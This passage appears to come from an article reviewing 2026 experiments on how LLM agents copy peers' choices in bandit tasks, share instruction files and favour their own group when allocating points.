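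These figures probably overstate copying, because once a group has gathered around one point, an agent that repeats its own choice counts as copying its neighbours. He and colleagues also tested programs that had no rule for copying anyone and estimated the payoffs across the grid from everything they had seen. These programs were still counted as copying in about 75% of rounds. The lattice experiment with students had a similar weakness.

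Agents that copied more earned only slightly more. The correlation between copying and earnings was 0.25, or 0.42 with random starting points, compared with 0.69 for people. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents copied positions with little regard for payoffs. That is possible, but the correlation doesn't measure how agents chose whom to copy.

In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), agents decided whether, when and whom to copy. Ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Before each choice, they could look at one peer's last choice and payoff, but thinking about this used part of a limited token budget. In 93% of comparable cases, when agents running GPT-OSS-20B used a copied option, it was better than the best one they had found alone.

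Copying still didn't help the population. GPT-OSS agents who could observe peers tried fewer options and earned 21% less in total than agents who worked alone. Agents using two other models earned 2% and 4% more when they could observe peers. None of the three differences was significant when Jha and colleagues compared populations that had spent the same number of tokens. The information about peers was useful, because a simple algorithm without a language model did significantly better with it. The result resembles Rogers' paradox, in which the ability to copy others doesn't raise a population's average fitness.

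In another experiment, groups of five agents wrote, revised and copied files of instructions for solving tasks. GPT-OSS-120B agents looked at a peer's file in 36% of rounds and GLM-5.3-Flash agents in 8%, so no single copying rate fits both. By the end, all five files in a GPT-OSS group usually descended from one agent's first revision, whereas the files of five agents working alone descended from almost five separate first revisions. When an algorithm did the copying, files from random peers worked about as well as files from peers chosen for their success, perhaps because good files had already spread to nearly everyone.

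Both teams showed agents their peers' choices and payoffs together. Researchers could test whether the payoffs mattered by hiding them from some agents, as Grujić and Lenaerts did with people.

Agents don't always go where payoffs are higher. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups allocated points over ten rounds. When one group became richer, members of the poorer group did not move to it on their own, even though moving was free. But many agents based on weaker models joined when the richer group invited them.
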